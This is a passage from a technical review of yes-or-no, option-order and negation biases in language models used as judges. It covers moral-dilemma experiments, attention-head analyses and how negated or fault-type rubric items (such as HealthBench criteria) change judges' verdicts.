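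The three wordings where "yes" keeps its meaning give better evidence of a pull towards agreement. In English, all five models said "yes" least often to "is it?", more often to "do you agree?" and most often to "don't you agree?". GPT-4o's share of "yes" replies rose from 37% to 42% and then 47%. The last wording is ambiguous, but the first two are clear and call for the same judgment. The models had to answer in one word, and Braun tried only one phrasing of each wording, so the size of the increase may differ with other prompts.

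### Moral dilemmas

The clearest reports of a lean towards "no" come from moral questions. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people. In their first study, models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. That preference alone could produce many "no" replies when the question is whether to act, so Cheung and colleagues also varied the phrasing while keeping the physical action the same. In a second study with 490 participants, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", unlike the people.

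Cheung and colleagues gave dilemmas to people and to four language models. Some of the dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. For these, they asked both whether the writer was wrong to do something and whether the writer would be wrong not to do it. 404 Media reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models.

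Answering "no" to both of those questions can be consistent, since it may be fine to lend a friend money and equally fine not to. People could also have consistently answered "no" to both, yet they showed a much smaller gap, which weakens this objection. But models may be more reluctant than people to call anyone's behaviour wrong, and such leniency towards the writer would look like a lean towards "no".

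Huang and Zhang's "wrong" and "acceptable" questions avoid this problem, because one of the two answers has to be "yes". The models' lean on these questions was small when nobody challenged them, but it changed when a user did. Huang and Zhang tested ten models with nine kinds of follow-up remark, including opinions, challenges, insults and support. The lean moved clearly towards "no" in 37 of the 90 combinations of model and remark, and towards "yes" in 9. The largest shift was 26 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6, after the user claimed to be certain of the opposite verdict.

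On arithmetic questions, the same claim of certainty moved six models towards "no" by an average of 19.5 points. Part of this shift may come from an existing lean that shows only when a model is ready to change its answer. Huang and Zhang checked the cases where a constant lean would cancel out, and found that the user's opinions still pushed all six models towards "no" more than challenges that stated no opinion did. A judge might face this pressure if it has to defend its verdict, but not if it marks a response in a single exchange.

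### Facts and short situations

If models learn to say "yes" from the text they train on, they should all lean the same way. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, used this prediction to study why people say "yes". Besides the social explanations described earlier, people may say "yes" because it is the more common answer in the language they hear, particularly as children. The social explanations don't apply to a language model, but it does learn from word frequency, so a consistent lean towards "yes" across models would support the frequency explanation.

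Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 open models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. One set of questions was about the properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, or whether a trolley does. The other set was about situations, each described in one sentence. For example, if Chao is making Yan's job easier, one question was whether Chao is helping Yan, and another was whether Chao is hindering Yan. In both sets, "yes" was right for exactly half of the questions. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word. They measured bias as the number of "yes" replies minus the number of "no" replies, divided by the number of questions.

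With no instructions or examples, all four families leaned towards "yes" on the properties. On the situations, Falcon still leaned towards "yes", but the other three leaned towards "no". Adding an instruction and two worked examples switched MPT to "no" on the properties and Falcon to "no" on the situations. All four models within a family leaned the same way on a given set of questions with a given prompt, but no family leaned the same way on every set and prompt.

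Training a model to follow instructions reduced the bias on average. On a scale where always saying "yes" scores 1, the bias fell by about 0.15 on the properties. On the situations, it fell by 0.17 with the worked examples and only 0.04 without them.

Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that the human tendency to say "yes" probably has mainly social causes. This is reasonable, but a model's training text differs greatly from the conversations a child hears, so the frequency of "yes" could still matter for people. The property questions have no opposites, so if a model answers "yes" when asked whether a trolley basks in the sun, the cause may be a bias towards "yes" or a lack of knowledge about trolleys. The situation questions are better here because helping and hindering are opposites, so a model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

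### Ratings and yes-or-no answers

A lean can also appear when a model chooses between two answers instead of giving a rating. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models play survey respondents with particular ages, backgrounds and political views. The models either rated 210 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", from 0 to 10 or chose between supporting and opposing them. Lu and colleagues counted a rating above 5 as support.

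| Way of answering | Share supporting the statement |
|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
| "Yes" for support, "no" for opposition | 60.7% |
| 1 for support, 0 for opposition | 65.7% |
| 0 for support, 1 for opposition | 58.7% |

Support fell under all three two-way formats, including the two without the word "no". So these models were mostly leaning towards opposition, rather than towards the word "no". The cut-off may explain some of the fall, because a respondent who rates a statement 6 might not say they support it.

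Lu and colleagues found instead that models leaned towards "no" when classifying 213 news headlines as positive or negative. The models said "yes" for 23.2% of headlines when asked "is this headline positive?" and for 40.7% when asked "is this headline negative?". The prompt explicitly defined "no" as the opposite sentiment, so these shares should add up to 100%, but they total only 64%, a net shift of 36 points towards "no". Many headlines are neither positive nor negative, which may have contributed to the shift.

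The lean towards "no" seems to depend on the question as well as the word. When the models answered with the letters K and L, they called 24.6% of the headlines positive, almost the same share as when they were asked "is this headline positive?". A general preference for the word "no" should have made the share noticeably lower with that question. Nearly all of the discrepancy came from the question about negative headlines.

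Lu and colleagues also compared the models' answers with human ratings of the headlines. The models' ratings showed no systematic lean relative to people's, but their two-way choices were too negative. Two-way questions can have the opposite effect on people. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in Honduras in which respondents were 13% more likely to answer "yes" on a two-way question than on a scale.

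### Logic questions and the meaning of "false"

Of the 29 models that Hasan and colleagues tested on logical inference, 15 leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". The leans ranged from 84 points towards "yes" in Qwen 3 0.6B to 66 points towards "no" in Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smallest Gemma 4 models. Size did not predict the direction of the lean within the Qwen 3 family. The models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters leaned towards "yes", and those with 4, 14 and 32 billion leaned towards "no".

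The more capable models mostly leaned towards "no". Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions with the answer "yes" and questions with the answer "no", and took the lower of the two as its score. Nine models scored better than guessing, and seven of them leaned towards "no", though one did so by only 2 points.

Some of that lean may come from the scoring. Suppose the premise is "Savir might be at the party", and the question is whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. The right answer is "no", because "might" doesn't imply "probably". The negated question asks whether it is false that Savir will probably be there, and Hasan and colleagues count only "yes" as correct. But the premise doesn't show that the conclusion is false, so a careful reasoner could answer "no" to both questions.

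Asking whether it is "valid" or "invalid" to conclude something removes this ambiguity. With that wording, Gemma 4 31B answered essentially every question correctly, so it couldn't have leaned noticeably towards either answer. Its accuracy with "true" and "false" was 85%. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly benefited, scoring 84% with "valid" and "invalid" and 83% with "true" and "false", so the ambiguity can't explain every model's errors.

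### The same model on different tasks

A model's lean depends heavily on the task and format, as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B show. GPT-4o had almost no lean on English legal texts or in Hwang and colleagues' judging experiment, but leaned strongly towards "yes" in Polish. Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards "yes" by 30 points when it answered the English legal questions in one word, and by 5 points in the judging experiment, where it could reason first. Both models were also among the five that leaned heavily towards "no" on headlines. An evaluator therefore has to measure a model's lean with the questions and format the judge will use, instead of looking up a figure and correcting for it.

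In the table, figures are net shifts in points, with a plus sign for "yes", wherever the experiment allows the calculation.

| Model | Task | Format | Lean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Llama 2 | Personality test | Agreement on a five-point scale | Yes | Sühr and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | English legal texts | Agree or disagree, one word | None clear (−2) | Braun |
| GPT-4o | Polish contract clauses | Agree or deny, one word | Yes (+32) | Braun |
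| GPT-4o | Judging | Affirmed and negated questions, reasoning first | Slightly no (−1) | Hwang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | English legal texts | Agree or disagree, one word | Yes (+30) | Braun |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Judging | Affirmed and negated questions, reasoning first | Yes (+5) | Hwang and colleagues |
| Average of five models, including both of these | News headlines | "Positive?" and "negative?" | No (−36) | Lu and colleagues |
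| Several models, but not GPT-4o | Moral dilemmas | A question and its reverse | No | Cheung and colleagues |
| Falcon, MPT, OLMo, Qwen 1.5 | Properties of things | Bare question | Yes | Bhatt and Ivanova |
| MPT, OLMo, Qwen 1.5 | One-sentence situations | Bare question | No | Bhatt and Ivanova |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logical inference | Affirmed and negated questions, first word only | Yes (+10) | Hasan and colleagues |
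| Claude Opus 4.7 | Logical inference | Affirmed and negated questions, first word only | No (−25) | Hasan and colleagues |

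## What pulls the answer: the word, its position or the verdict?

Reversing a question once can show that a judge's answers are biased, but it can't show whether the bias comes from the word, its position in the list of options or the verdict. The cause matters because alternating the order of the options would correct only a preference for a position.

Huang separated the effects of the word, its position and the verdict in a large experiment on moral choices. The models weren't grading anything, so the effect sizes may not carry over to judges, but the method would work for most yes-or-no questions.

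### Separating the word from its position

Huang used 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and harming one person to save others. In each, one course of action serves the greater good but breaks a moral rule. Huang gave the models the story and asked either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" that course, with everything else unchanged. Huang also varied the order of the options, using either "yes or no" or "no or yes". The study tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, most with several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

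Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses the greater-good course when "yes" endorses it (the "approve" question), and p₋ the probability when "no" endorses it (the "oppose" question). Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

The sum shows which course the model favours, because a pull towards "yes" raises p₊ and lowers p₋, so its effects tend to cancel out. The difference shows the pull, because the model's opinion cancels out instead. This bias is the same as the net shift, so a bias of −0.40 is a net shift of 40 points towards "no".

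Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Options in the prompt | "Yes" to "approve?" | "Yes" to "oppose?" | p₊ | p₋ | Stance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | 40% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| "no or yes" | 50% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

The model slightly favours the greater-good course in both rows, but its bias depends on the order of the options. A preference for a word has the same effect in both rows, while a preference for a position pushes towards "yes" in one row and "no" in the other. Half the sum of the two biases therefore gives the pull of the word, and half the difference gives the pull of the position:

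word = ½(−0.40 + −0.20) = −0.30

position = ½(−0.40 − −0.20) = −0.10

The two add up to −0.40, the bias an evaluator would see with the usual "yes or no" wording. The negative signs mean this model tends to choose the word "no" and the option printed last.

### Replacing the words with letters

The word term still combines the effect of the word "yes" with the effect of the affirmative verdict it expresses. To separate them, Huang had models answer the same questions with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Half of the prompts swapped the letters' meanings, and half printed the options in the opposite order. Over all eight combinations, preferences for a letter or a position cancel out, and so does the model's opinion. If the model still tends to choose whichever letter stands for "yes", it is biased toward the affirmative verdict. A score of +0.42 means that it chose that letter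 71% of the time.

The table gives results for some of the configurations. The total is the bias with "yes or no" and equals the sum of the word and position terms, apart from rounding. Positive numbers are pulls towards "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict.

| Model and reasoning setting | Total | Word | Position | Verdict (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
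| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, none | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |

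Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest total. It answered "yes" to about 5% of the questions when the prompt listed "yes" first and about 26% when it listed "no" first.

As with forbidding and allowing, "no" to both questions might be an honest answer. But then Sonnet 4.5 should also have favoured the letter that stood for "no", and it didn't. Only 11 dilemmas had enough usable replies for that comparison. With the labels 1 and 2, which covered all 18, it did lean towards the negative verdict, but only by 0.13. Huang also tried "I do" and "I do not" as labels, with each standing for "yes" in half of the prompts. On the nine dilemmas with enough usable replies, Sonnet 4.5 chose "I do not" about 80% of the time. Its bias therefore seems to come mostly from negative words. (The exact size of the −0.91 is less certain, because only 43% of the planned sets of replies were complete.)

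GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. With "yes" and "no" as labels, its total lean was close to zero, so it would have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions. With letters, it leaned strongly towards the affirmative verdict. It did the same with numbers, plus and minus signs, and two sets of words, at every reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent. It had a similar lean with letters and numbers, but not with plus and minus signs.

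Huang interprets Luna's result as a large pull towards the affirmative verdict that the usual test can't detect. But if that pull were just as strong when Luna answered "yes" or "no", Luna would have to avoid the word "yes" about as strongly for the total to be near zero. There is little sign of that, since Luna leaned towards "I do" when that was a label. The pull may arise only when the model has to translate its verdict into a code. It would then affect judges that return letters or numbers, but not judges that answer "yes" or "no".

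Luna's pull also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the experiment, rewriting whole questions to ask about the opposite action instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's verdict pull with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is not clearly different from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared where there had been almost none.

All 23 configurations had at least one pull that was statistically distinguishable from zero, and 20 still did after correction for multiple comparisons. The mix of pulls varied across configurations, and neither newer nor larger models were consistently less affected.

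In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, a follow-up that includes some newer models, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whether people in short stories had acted wrongly. They asked in six languages and also reversed each question with a term such as "right". When the models had to begin with "yes" or "no", all of them leaned towards "no" in every language, by an average net shift of 22 points. When they instead chose between two written-out statements, they leaned slightly towards the one that used the question's own term. For example, after "was what Finn did wrong?", they were somewhat more likely to choose the statement containing "wrong". A general reluctance to accept what a question proposes would have produced the opposite result, so the lean towards "no" seems to come from the yes-or-no format.

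### Why the bias is largest when a model is undecided

Huang also measured the models' opinions without yes-or-no questions. The models rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action was, using several scales and wordings, and the difference between the ratings gave a stance from −1 to +1. A model that clearly favoured one course usually answered "approve?" and "oppose?" consistently, but a model with a stance near zero often contradicted itself.

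A simple model describes this pattern. Write θ for the stance, *m* for the strength of the pull and *s* for how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. Then

p₊ = σ((θ + *m*)/*s*) and p₋ = σ((θ − *m*)/*s*)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. Suppose *m* is −0.3 and *s* is 0.2. For an undecided model (θ = 0), p₊ is 18% and p₋ is 82%, a bias of −0.64. For a model with a firm opinion (θ = 0.9), p₊ is 95% and p₋ is almost 100%, so the bias is less than 5 points. The pull is equally strong in both cases, but in the second it is too weak to change the answer.

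A model's average bias therefore depends on how many of the test cases are close calls for that model. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no pull from the word or its position, which is good evidence that both pulls are weak. Gemini 3 Flash also had a total near zero, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The fitted model suggests that Gemini has a pull towards "no" and another towards the first option, which partly cancel out and rarely affect its answers because so few of the dilemmas are close.

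Huang tested the formula by fitting it to Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and predicting the results on ten new dilemmas. It predicted a word pull of −0.44 and a position pull of −0.37, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. It was much worse at predicting individual dilemmas, and for position, reusing the old average would have been more accurate.

If judges behave the same way, testing them only on obviously right and obviously wrong responses would make them look more consistent than they are. GPT-5's contradictory verdicts on the video game and the charity theft fit this pattern.

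### What reasoning removed

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's total went from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04.

Reasoning had varied effects in other models. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position pull shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its pull towards the word "no" stayed at about −0.15. Luna's total hardly changed as its reasoning setting rose from none to high, although its verdict pull with letters halved. GPT-5.4-mini's total rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

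Reasoning settings are a poor guide to how much a model reasoned. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 on 99.1%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens (pieces of text), it typically used seven. An evaluator who turns reasoning on and sees no improvement should check whether the judge reasoned.

Between June and August 2026, the effect of option order on Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved, although the model name and settings stayed the same. Its bias on reversed questions didn't change. The comparison is small, but it suggests that a hosted judge's biases can change after evaluators have tested it.

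### Attention to the word "No"

Huang observed only the models' answers. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its main task, which was close to judging, gave a model a question and a proposed answer, such as "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?", and told it to reply "Yes" or "No". The models usually rejected too many correct answers. Mistral 7B, for example, accepted only 16% of the correct answers to a set of school maths problems.

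Language models process text partly through attention heads, components that control how much each word draws on the words before it. Yu and colleagues measured how much each head attended to the "Yes" and the "No" in the instruction. At each later position in the prompt, a head's score is

(*a*ₙₒ + *a*ᵧₑₛ) × log(*a*ₙₒ / *a*ᵧₑₛ)

where *a*ₙₒ and *a*ᵧₑₛ are the attention weights on the two words. A head that puts 0.08 on "No" and 0.02 on "Yes" scores 0.10 × log 4, or about 0.14. Swapping the weights gives −0.14. The total is therefore high for heads that attend strongly to the two options and favour "No".

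The same heads tended to score highest whatever the subject, with overlaps of 74–80% between kinds of question. Models with higher total scores on a question also tended to be more confident in "No", with correlations between 0.36 and 0.63. These correlations don't show that the heads cause the bias, because a model already moving towards "No" for some other reason might attend to the word more as a result.

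Yu and colleagues then retrained the highest-scoring heads on questions that the model could answer but whose correct answer it had rejected, so the right reply was always "Yes". Afterwards, the models accepted many more correct answers. But the published figures imply that on the maths problems, Mistral's acceptance rate rose from about 16% to 78% for correct answers and from about 15% to 76% for wrong ones. It had become much more willing to say "Yes" without getting noticeably better at telling right from wrong. The results were better on questions that require combining several facts, where Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 72% to 76%.

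This is stronger evidence than the correlations, but training a model only on "Yes" would probably make it say "Yes" more often whichever heads were retrained. Yu and colleagues also retrained randomly chosen heads and mostly got worse results, which suggests that the selected heads play a particular role. Switching those heads off, without teaching the model to say "Yes", would be a cleaner test of whether they cause the original bias.

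### Saying "no" for lack of knowledge

Some of the same researchers later studied when the bias appears. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) compared yes-or-no questions with versions that asked the model to choose between two statements, such as a claim and its negation. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models on seven sets of factual questions. For each model, they first sorted the questions by whether the model's knowledge of the answer was correct, wrong or missing.

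The extra lean towards "no" in the yes-or-no format was strongest when the model had no relevant knowledge. It appeared in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. This is the reverse of the early account of acquiescence in people, who were thought to agree when unsure.

The sorting gives only a correlation, because questions a model can't answer may differ from the others in many ways. But Song and colleagues also changed the prompts. Supplying the missing facts reduced the bias but did not remove it. They also let the models reply "Unanswerable". On questions beyond GPT-4o's knowledge where the right answer was "yes", GPT-4o switched to "Unanswerable" for 62% of its "no" replies but only 34% of its "yes" replies. Many of the original "no" replies seem to have meant "not as far as I know". A judge that can't check a claim might reject it for the same reason and look strict when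 it is only uncertain.

On questions that Qwen 2.5 7B could answer, adding the "Unanswerable" option also changed 60% of its correct "no" replies to "Unanswerable".

Even without an option to decline, every model except Mistral usually leaned less towards "no" when the prompt listed "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" after the question. This fits Huang's finding that much of Sonnet 4.5's bias came from negative words.

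The results on reasoning seem to disagree, because asking these models to think step by step mostly increased the bias. But Song and colleagues measured bias as the gap between the two formats, and reasoning helped the models more when they chose between statements than when they answered "yes" or "no". Their models were also older, and their questions were about facts rather than moral choices. A "think step by step" instruction may not have the same effect as the reasoning built into newer models.

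These results also somewhat weaken the case that attention to the word "No" explains the bias. Supplying facts lowered both the bias and the attention to "No", but step-by-step reasoning lowered the average attention score while mostly raising the bias.

### How common the answer words are

Models may also favour an answer because its word is common in their training text. Hasan and colleagues cite work from 2021 that found this bias in models classifying text from a few examples. That work estimated the bias by giving a model an input with no content and checking which answer the model preferred.

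Labels can have a similar effect. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models tended to choose the answer labelled "A", even when it was not printed first. "A" is a very common word, but it is also the first letter of the alphabet and the usual label for the first option in a quiz, so this result doesn't show that frequency is the cause.

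For "yes" and "no", the evidence is weaker still. *First Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Flowchart Comprehension for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) suggests, only as a possible explanation, that models say "yes" too often because their training data contains too many affirmative answers. Bhatt and Ivanova found opposite leans, which counts against this explanation.

Later stages of training affect the balance of answers too. *RBCorr* (2026) found that versions of a model trained to follow instructions usually spread their answers more evenly than the original versions did. But that training changes much more than how often "yes" and "no" appear in the training data. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different proportions of the two words, and none of these studies did that.

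## Does a negated rubric item get a different verdict?

Small judges fairly often give a negated rubric item a different verdict. When Han and Kim gave six low-cost judges the same requirements in affirmative and negated form, the verdict changed in 12% to 14% of cases. A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict far less often. Unlike whole questions, some rubric items describe a fault and carry negative points, so a verdict of "met" can count against the response.

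### Three ways to write one requirement

Suppose a counsellor in a support chat should end by summing up the conversation. A rubric writer can require the summary, forbid leaving it out, or deduct points if it is missing.

| Form | Rubric item | Right answer if the counsellor summarised | Right answer if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | "Summarises at the end" | Met | Not met |
| Negated | "Does not finish without summarising" | Met | Not met |
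| Fault | "Fails to summarise at the end" | Not met | Met |

The negated item needs two negative words, "not" and "without", because one alone would reverse the requirement. It resembles the questionnaire item "I am not quiet", and people make mistakes on such items too.

Rewording can't always remove the negation. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model rewrite criteria so that meeting them is always good. This changes "Fails to mention the recommended dose range" to "Mentions the recommended dose range", but it also changes "Recommends an unsafe treatment" to "Does not recommend an unsafe treatment", which adds a "not". For a prohibition, the writer has to choose between an item that contains a negation and an item for which "met" means a bad response. Another weakness of the version with "not" is that a response that recommends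 nothing will meet it.

### When "met" means a bad response

Many criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, describe faults of this kind. Doctors wrote the criteria, and each is worth between −10 and +10 points, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Both *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reproduce the judge's prompt, under which the judge decides whether the response meets the criterion, not whether the response is good. In the prompt's own example, a user asks whether smoking is good for them and the assistant answers that it is bad. The criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", so the right verdict is "false" because the assistant's answer is accurate.

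Writing a rubric item as a fault instead of a requirement can change the score even if the judge makes no mistakes. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the score is the sum of the points for all items met, divided by the sum of the positive points. Suppose a response has no summary but meets the rubric's two other requirements, worth 6 and 4 points. If the summary is a requirement worth 5 points, the response scores 10 out of 15, or 0.67. If a missing summary is instead a fault worth −5 points, the response scores 5 out of 10, or 0.50.

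Negative points also change how a bias towards "yes" affects the score. Gunjal and colleagues reworded faults in positive form, so every "yes" raised the score. With HealthBench's criteria, a judge that answers "yes" too often awards too many points for requirements and deducts too many for faults. These errors partly cancel out, as they do on a balanced questionnaire, but only if the rubric has enough of both kinds of item.

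When checking the judge, an evaluator also has to reverse its answers to items that describe a fault. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* does this before calculating the judge's true positive and true negative rates. Otherwise, a correct "false" for "is overly verbose" would count as an unfavourable verdict on a concise response.

Other rubrics also include items that describe similar faults. In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had legal experts write 12,337 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) has the judge answer "PRESENT" or "NOT_PRESENT", which sounds less like approval than "met" does. But for faults, the judge must answer "PRESENT" whether the response does something bad or omits something the item requires, so the judge still has to work out the item's polarity.

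One result suggests that deductions can go wrong in practice. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 marked outputs of intermediate, good and excellent quality. It gave the better outputs more positive points (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 on average) but also deducted more from them (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The totals are therefore 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which puts the excellent outputs last. A judge that took "met" as praise would produce this pattern, but so would a fair judge if the better outputs were longer and gave more opportunities for error.

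### One requirement in four forms

Han and Kim tested 12 criteria for a counsellor's behaviour, each in four forms. For the closing summary, these were roughly as follows:

| Form | Rubric item |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn. |
| Negated | The counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising the conversation. |
| Conditional | If the client has not said that no summary is needed, the counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn. |
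| Exception | The counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn. This does not apply if the client has said that no summary is needed. |

The affirmative and negated items are meant to be equivalent, and so are the conditional and exception items. Each item had a Korean and an English version. The judges were two models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. They marked each item "met", "violated" or "not applicable" for 60 real support conversations, which a model had translated into Korean, and 144 short invented ones.

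The judges gave different verdicts on the affirmative and negated items in 14.1% of cases with Korean rubrics and 12.1% with English rubrics. The rates for conditional and exception items were similar, at 14.9% and 11.0%, so these kinds of wording can change verdicts too.

The share of equivalent pairs that received different verdicts varied widely between judges, as the table below shows. The table covers only the invented conversations. It combines both kinds of pair, so it doesn't show the effect of negation alone.

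| Judge | Korean rubric | English rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.3% | 9.7% |

The averages of these columns are 13.0% for Korean rubrics and 6.8% for English ones, but English helped much less on real conversations. Those conversations supplied five sixths of the verdicts, and the overall rates imply that about 14.8% of their pairs received different verdicts with Korean rubrics and 12.5% with English ones.

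Han and Kim also ran Claude Opus 5.5 for reference. On the invented conversations, it changed its verdict between affirmative and negated items in 3.5% of cases with Korean rubrics and never with English ones. These low rates may reflect the model's greater ability or its reasoning, which the researchers couldn't turn off. Opus also returned no usable verdict in 9.5% of cases, nearly always because it ran out of space, and those cases may have been the harder ones.

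Negated items also made the score depend more on the choice of judge. On the invented conversations, agreement between judges from different companies was 0.83 for affirmative Korean items and 0.51 for negated ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In English, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.78. Most of the extra disagreement in Korean came from five of the 12 criteria, including the closing summary and a recommendation to seek professional help. For the other seven, agreement on negated items was fairly similar in Korean and English. With only 12 invented conversations per criterion, the pattern may be partly due to chance.

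### How many of the changes are mistakes?

No person labelled the conversations, so Han and Kim could measure only whether the judges were consistent. They argue that when a judge gives different verdicts on two equivalent items, one verdict must be wrong, but this holds only if the items are in fact equivalent.

Some negated items may not be equivalent to their affirmative versions. One affirmative item requires the counsellor to ask about the client's situation before giving the first piece of advice. The negated version says that the counsellor does not give the first piece of advice without having asked. A counsellor who neither asks nor advises clearly complies with the negated version but arguably fails the affirmative one.

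The "not applicable" option creates a similar problem. Another item requires a counsellor who gives medical or legal information to tell the client to check it with a professional. If the counsellor gives no such information, a judge might reasonably answer "not applicable" to the affirmative version and "met" to the negated one. The 14.1% and 12.1% figures include such changes, although neither answer faults the counsellor.

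Claude drafted all the items, the invented conversations and the instructions, and no person reviewed them before the experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano translated the items back to check that the Korean matched the English, but they didn't check whether the affirmative versions matched the negated ones. Claude's authorship might also have helped the Claude judges. Sonnet 5.5 was the most consistent judge with Korean rubrics, but Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent with English ones, so any advantage didn't extend to every Claude model.

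Randomness also accounts for some of the changes. GPT-5.4 nano often gave different answers to the same request, which probably contributed to its 24.3%. Randomness can't explain much of Haiku's 15.6%, because Haiku's repeated answers were much more stable.

### The right evidence and the wrong answer

The closing-summary item shows most clearly that negation itself can mislead a judge. In 25 combinations of judge and conversation, the verdict differed between the affirmative and negated items in Korean but not in English. In 23 of the 25, the verdict on the negated Korean item contradicted the other three verdicts. One of these was the case described earlier, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 read the evidence correctly but inverted the rule.

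A similar mistake occurred in English. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) used a HealthBench criterion that a response passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. In the invented test case, a user said that a clinic's directory named Desk Azure and asked where to collect a document. The bad response asked the user which desk the directory named. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the response asked a follow-up question and should therefore fail, but then answered that the criterion was met, "meaning it fails the rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna also passed the response, without giving a reason.

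HealthBench's instructions may have encouraged Haiku's mistake. They require "true" when a bad response is graded on an undesirable criterion, but this criterion uses "true" for a good response. Haiku seems to have applied the general rule even though the criterion included its own instructions for "true" and "false". A judge can therefore understand the response and the criterion and still make a mistake when it converts its conclusion into the required answer.

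Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested that conversion without negating anything. They had seven judges score responses on the usual scale and on a reversed one, where 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent", then converted the reversed scores back and checked how often the two matched. To allow for randomness, they also ran the usual scale twice. In 34 of 35 combinations of judge and test set, reversing the scale produced less agreement than repeating the request. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 98% of the time when the scale stayed the same and 81% when it was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Changing which answer means "good" can therefore change verdicts even when the description of a good response stays the same.

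### Reversing what the criterion requires

A different test reverses the meaning of a criterion and checks whether the verdict reverses too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the responses. Another small model wrote a reversed version of one criterion for each conversation, and the judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, marked the same response against the original and reversed criteria.

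| Judge's two answers | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| One met, one not met | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Neither met | 82.4% | 64.7% |
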